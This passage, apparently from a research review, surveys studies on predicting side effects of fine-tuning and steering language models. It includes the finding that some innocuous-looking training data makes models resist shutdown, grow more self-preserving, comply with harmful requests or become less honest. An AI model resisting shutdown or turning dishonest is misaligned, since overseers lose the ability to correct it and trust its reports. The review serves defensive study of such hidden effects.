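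SFT on data that targets no trait moved the same three traits in the same directions, but only by 0.15, 0.15 and −0.34, so this kind of control may underestimate drift. Responses meant to display a strong trait may share a feature, such as a more opinionated tone, that neutral responses lack.

The choice of model that writes the training responses can also matter. In an earlier experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary responses from three other models, without asking those models to show any trait. Llama's traits generally shifted towards those of the model that wrote the responses. The correlation was 0.90 for Qwen3-8B and 0.71 for GPT-4.1 mini, but 0.38 for Nemotron, which was no better than chance. A developer who uses another model to write examples of honest disagreement may therefore teach some of that model's other habits.

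Drift makes several of the forecasts look more informative than they are. If SFT makes most models less caring, whatever trait it targets, then results from one model will correctly predict a loss of care in another. The correlation of 0.71 includes such predictions. To find out how much of it is due to training the target trait, a researcher would have to subtract each trait's drift before comparing the models.

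### Harm from training good traits

Several seemingly harmless traits made the models worse in other ways. The table lists the strongest SFT effects that had the same direction in all three models. The figures are averages.

| Trained trait | Trait that increased | Spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | Self-preservation | +1.10 |
| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.84 |
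| Willingness to take risks | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.65 |
| Cooperation | Punitiveness | +0.62 |
| Rule-based ethics | Self-preservation | +0.57 |
| Virtue ethics | Spitefulness | +0.56 |

If compliance had the spread of 1.5 used in the earlier example, a rise of 0.84 would take a score of 10 to about 29. A cooperative model may do more of what users ask, which would explain its greater compliance with harmful requests. That would not explain why cooperation training also made the models more punitive and lowered their agreeableness and care for the user by 0.52 each. Cooperative people tend to be kinder, so the forecast from human psychology was wrong about all four effects.

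Drift may account for some of the harm from cooperation training. In Qwen3.5-9B, SFT on other traits raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.56 on average, and lowered care for the user by more than cooperation training did across the three models. The drift figures cover one model and the cooperation figures cover three, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't isolate the effect of cooperation training. But the loss of care, at least, may have little to do with cooperation, though a developer would still need to know about it.

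### Why symmetry matters

The first-order gradient rule predicts this symmetry for small steps, but the prediction mostly failed for SFT, where the correlation was 0.18. For example, training models towards honesty-humility, a trait from personality psychology that combines sincerity with modesty, lowered narcissism by 0.59, while training them to be narcissistic lowered honesty-humility by only 0.08. A researcher who only trained models to be narcissistic might conclude that the two traits were unrelated and miss a useful way to reduce narcissism.

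A prediction can also overestimate a side effect. Training models to be spiteful raised their power-seeking by 0.43, but training them to seek power raised their spitefulness by only 0.12. Someone who had seen only the first result might have expected the second to be much larger.

Hunter and colleagues tried to make the comparison fair by excluding cases in which a trait was already so close to 0 or 100 that it could barely move. When training B lowered A, they instead used the result of training B downward, with its sign reversed, if they had one. They had such results only for SFT on seven traits.

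Those seven traits could provide more direct evidence about repairs, especially if sycophancy was one of them. But the paper's text doesn't name them, so it doesn't show whether training sycophancy downward made the models more honest. Across all the downward runs, spillover was about as large relative to the trained change as in the upward runs.

### Traits that change together

Even without symmetry, some traits tended to rise and fall together. Hunter and colleagues looked for groups of such traits with factor analysis, a method for explaining many correlated measurements with a few underlying quantities, or factors. They treated each altered version of a model like a person taking a personality test, and measured 19 traits across 73 to 89 versions per model. Three factors accounted for about half of the variation.

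| Factor | Traits that rise with it | Traits that fall with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narcissism, claiming superintelligence, willingness to take risks, power-seeking, sycophancy, claiming sentience, acquiring resources | |
| 2 | Agreeableness, care for the user, care for animals, virtue ethics | Punitiveness, spitefulness, neuroticism |
| 3 | Honesty-humility, cooperation, rule-based ethics | |

The same factors appeared in all three models, with similarity scores of at least 0.92, while randomly shuffled data rarely scored above 0.58. The number of factors is less certain. A standard test supported four factors for Nemotron, but only one or two for each model when limited to the SFT runs that raised a trait.

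Sycophancy is grouped with narcissism and power-seeking rather than with agreeableness and care for the user, which is surprising if sycophancy is an excess of agreeableness. This grouping is mildly encouraging for a developer who wants to remove flattery and keep a model kind. Baek and colleagues found that sycophancy training caused little broader misalignment, but they didn't measure narcissism or power-seeking, so their finding doesn't contradict the grouping.

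The factors describe which traits changed together across many different interventions, most of which raised a trait, so they don't show what happens when a developer lowers one. Honesty-humility and narcissism are in separate groups, yet training honesty-humility reduced narcissism. Sycophancy and honesty are also in separate groups, so the grouping alone can't rule out a similar effect between them.

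The groups were also hard to find in the models' activations. In an earlier set of 24 fine-tuned models, Hunter and colleagues measured how fine-tuning had shifted each model's activations on neutral prompts. The shifts pointed in broadly similar directions for every pair of models, even when the trained traits had opposite effects on behavior. About half the length of each shift came from a component that all the models shared. After the researchers removed this component, the shifts for traits they expected to be opposites were no more opposed than those for random pairs.

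### Forecasts from a model's activations

The asymmetry between traits also appears when a model is steered without training. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering one behavior changed 66 others in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect. Among the pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. In one model, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

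The similarity between two steering directions is the same in either order, so no measure of it can predict when training away behavior A will affect B differently than training away B affects A. The best measure that Ong and colleagues tried explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A developer therefore can't conclude that two behaviors are independent just because their directions are nearly at right angles.

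Their own method uses a different direction to detect a behavior than to cause it. They first record the model's activations on ordinary text and learn how activations in one layer relate to those a few layers later. They also train a probe for each behavior, which estimates from the later activations how strongly a response shows it. The predicted effect of steering A on B is

⟨W v_A, r_B⟩

where v_A is the steering direction for A, W carries it forward to the later layer, r_B is the probe for B, and the brackets mean the inner product. Swapping A and B changes both the direction and the probe, so the two predictions can have different signs.

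This method got the sign right for 68% to 78% of the side effects in the tenth it predicted to be largest, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. But it predicted size less accurately than a simple average of how much each behavior changed when other behaviors were steered. As in the drift result, some behaviors moved easily whatever the researchers were trying to change. The method applies to steering, and nobody has shown that it works as well for fine-tuning.

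In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to imitate the effect of training data without changing any weights. They ran a model on the data, took its activations at the end of each example, and averaged them. They then added a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it answered test questions. In one experiment, training on each dataset could make a model favor a particular animal, person or place that the examples never mentioned. The table shows how often, in percent, Qwen3-14B named each one as its favorite.

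| Hidden preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The first two forecasts were close. The third had the right direction but missed most of the effect, and the fourth had the wrong direction. Drift explains the fourth forecast's error, because training on ordinary data reduced the preference for New York to 0.8%. The special data raised the preference slightly compared with that control, as forecast, but a developer who relied on the forecast would have been badly wrong about the finished model.

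These forecasts used about a fifth of the computing time that training needs. However, Wang and colleagues tried a range of multiples and reported the best result, which a developer who didn't know the true effect could not do. They correctly predicted that unsafe behavior would rise for all four datasets, but they ranked two sets of ordinary instructions as riskier than two sets of code when the code was riskier.

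Zhang and colleagues used a model's activations on each question, recorded before harmful fine-tuning, in a regression to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterward. On questions not used to fit it, the regression explained 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores for two versions of Qwen2.5-32B. Fitting the regression requires the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so the method could extend the results of a pilot training run to more questions but can't replace the pilot.

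Persona vectors, a 2025 method that represents character traits as directions in a model's activations, are another way to screen training data. But similarity between these directions may not reliably predict side effects, given the results on steering and symmetry.

A related approach is to ask the fine-tuned model what has changed. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 publicly available fine-tuned models, many trained for purposes unrelated to safety. They compared each model with its original on 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories. They then trained an introspection adapter, a small set of added weights that helps a fine-tuned model describe whether it has become safer or riskier in each category.

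The adapter also worked on models and categories outside its training data. Earlier adapters had learned to report behaviors that researchers had implanted, so this one is better suited to a developer looking for accidental damage. However, it covers only compliance with harmful requests and needs a model that has already been fine-tuned. A developer could use it as a quick check on a pilot but would still need a full set of tests to confirm the model's reports.

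### Forecasts from reading the data

A developer could also ask a strong model to read the training examples and predict their side effects. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) tested this with 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 faults, including sycophancy and deception. For each combination, the forecaster gave the probability that supervised fine-tuning would make the fault more common. An increase counted only if it was statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless training caused in the same model.

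AUROC measures a forecaster's accuracy as the chance that it gives a higher probability to a random case in which the fault increased than to a random one in which it did not. Random guessing scores 0.5. Frontier models scored from 0.48 to 0.65 when simply asked for a forecast, and models predicting their own changes scored 0.45.

A more structured method reached 0.80. A model first searches the dataset and writes a report on any patterns that could cause misbehavior. Another step uses the report to rate how consistently the data pushes towards the fault in question, and how strongly towards misbehavior of any kind. A logistic regression combines these ratings with how often the fault increased in earlier training runs and how often the model already shows it.

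The regression relied almost entirely on the rating for misbehavior of any kind. This fits the drift results, where a general effect was also more useful for prediction than a link between particular traits.

The predicted probabilities were only modestly more accurate than a constant guess. Their average squared error was 0.134, compared with about 0.17 for always guessing 22%, the approximate share of test cases in which faults increased. Chen and colleagues also used the method to remove risky examples from a real dataset. This reduced misbehavior on their multiple-choice tests, but the benefit in longer conversations was unclear.

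The datasets either trained models to misbehave, contained ordinary material, or mixed the two. None was designed to remove a misbehavior, and the forecasts covered only increases in misbehavior. A developer might therefore use the method to predict that training away one misbehavior will introduce another, but not to predict that removing sycophancy will improve honesty.

Some harmful datasets look ordinary. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built an automated search for such datasets and found 6,575, each with about 150 examples, that produced one of eight target behaviors, such as resisting shutdown or recommending self-harm. One consists of everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

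Twenty-one machine-learning researchers tried to predict the effects of 64 of these datasets. In 63% of trials, they named a behavior that the dataset caused, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 86% of trials, partly because it often chose resistance to shutdown, which 67% of the datasets caused. When only the behavior that the search had targeted counted as correct, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57% and the researchers 21%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

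In Chen and colleagues' tests, the same model was 49% accurate on evenly balanced cases, no better than chance. They asked whether a particular fault would increase at all, whereas Ye and colleagues told the model that the data caused at least one of eight behaviors and asked which. A strong model may therefore be good at suggesting what to test for but bad at judging whether a dataset is safe.

For 20% of the full collection, three different model judges all failed to pick the target behavior. The search deliberately looked for data whose effects were hard to foresee, so this rate can't be applied to ordinary datasets. But hidden effects do occur in practice. Ye and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that business-skills data used to train Claude Opus 4.7 made the model less honest, which was discovered after deployment.

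Ye and colleagues found all of their datasets by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model, then tried them on five other models. In 72% of cases, the side effect appeared in all five, which supports using small models for pilots. The figure was 84% when the judges had predicted the effect and 53% when none of them had, so a pilot on a different model is most likely to miss the effects that are hardest to predict by reading. Some datasets also failed to produce the same effect when the researchers repeated the training, so a single pilot can show a side effect that doesn't recur or miss one that does.

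Reading the fine-tuning data can't reveal side effects that depend on what the model learned earlier. Hahm and colleagues created behavioral couplings by training a model on documents before fine-tuning it. Neither the fine-tuning data nor a pilot on a model that hadn't been trained on those documents would have exposed the couplings, but a short pilot on the actual model could have.

### A cheap sequence of tests

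The following sequence is an inference from these results, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Suppose a developer wants to train a model to be less sycophantic.

1. Choose the traits to protect and score the original model on at least 100 questions for each. For this repair, they might be honesty, willingness to accept good evidence, care for the user, agreeableness, refusal of harmful requests and willingness to answer harmless ones.
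2. Write a system prompt that asks for the behavior the training is meant to produce, and score the model again with it. Hunter and colleagues mostly tested prompts that raised a trait, so this may work less well for reducing one.
3. Have a strong model read a sample of the training data and list possible side effects. Add tests for any that are missing, but don't treat an empty list as evidence of safety.
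4. Train two small pilots on the actual model, with different random seeds and the planned training method. Fifty examples may be enough for SFT. Train two control copies on the same amount of unrelated data, with responses from the same source. If this costs too much, use a smaller model from the same family.
5. If a trait gets worse in both pilots compared with the controls, add examples that protect it and repeat the pilots. If it gets worse in the controls too, the cause is probably drift, and mixing in some of the model's original assistant training may help.
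6. Score every trait again after the full run.

Scoring one version of the model on six traits, with 100 questions for each, takes 600 responses. Scoring the original model, the prompted model, two pilots and two controls would take 3,600 responses and as many judge scores, which is little compute next to most full training runs. The pilots will probably underestimate the side effects of the full run, because spillover tends to grow as the trained trait changes more. Even a slight worsening of a trait is therefore worth taking seriously if it appears in both pilots and not in the controls.
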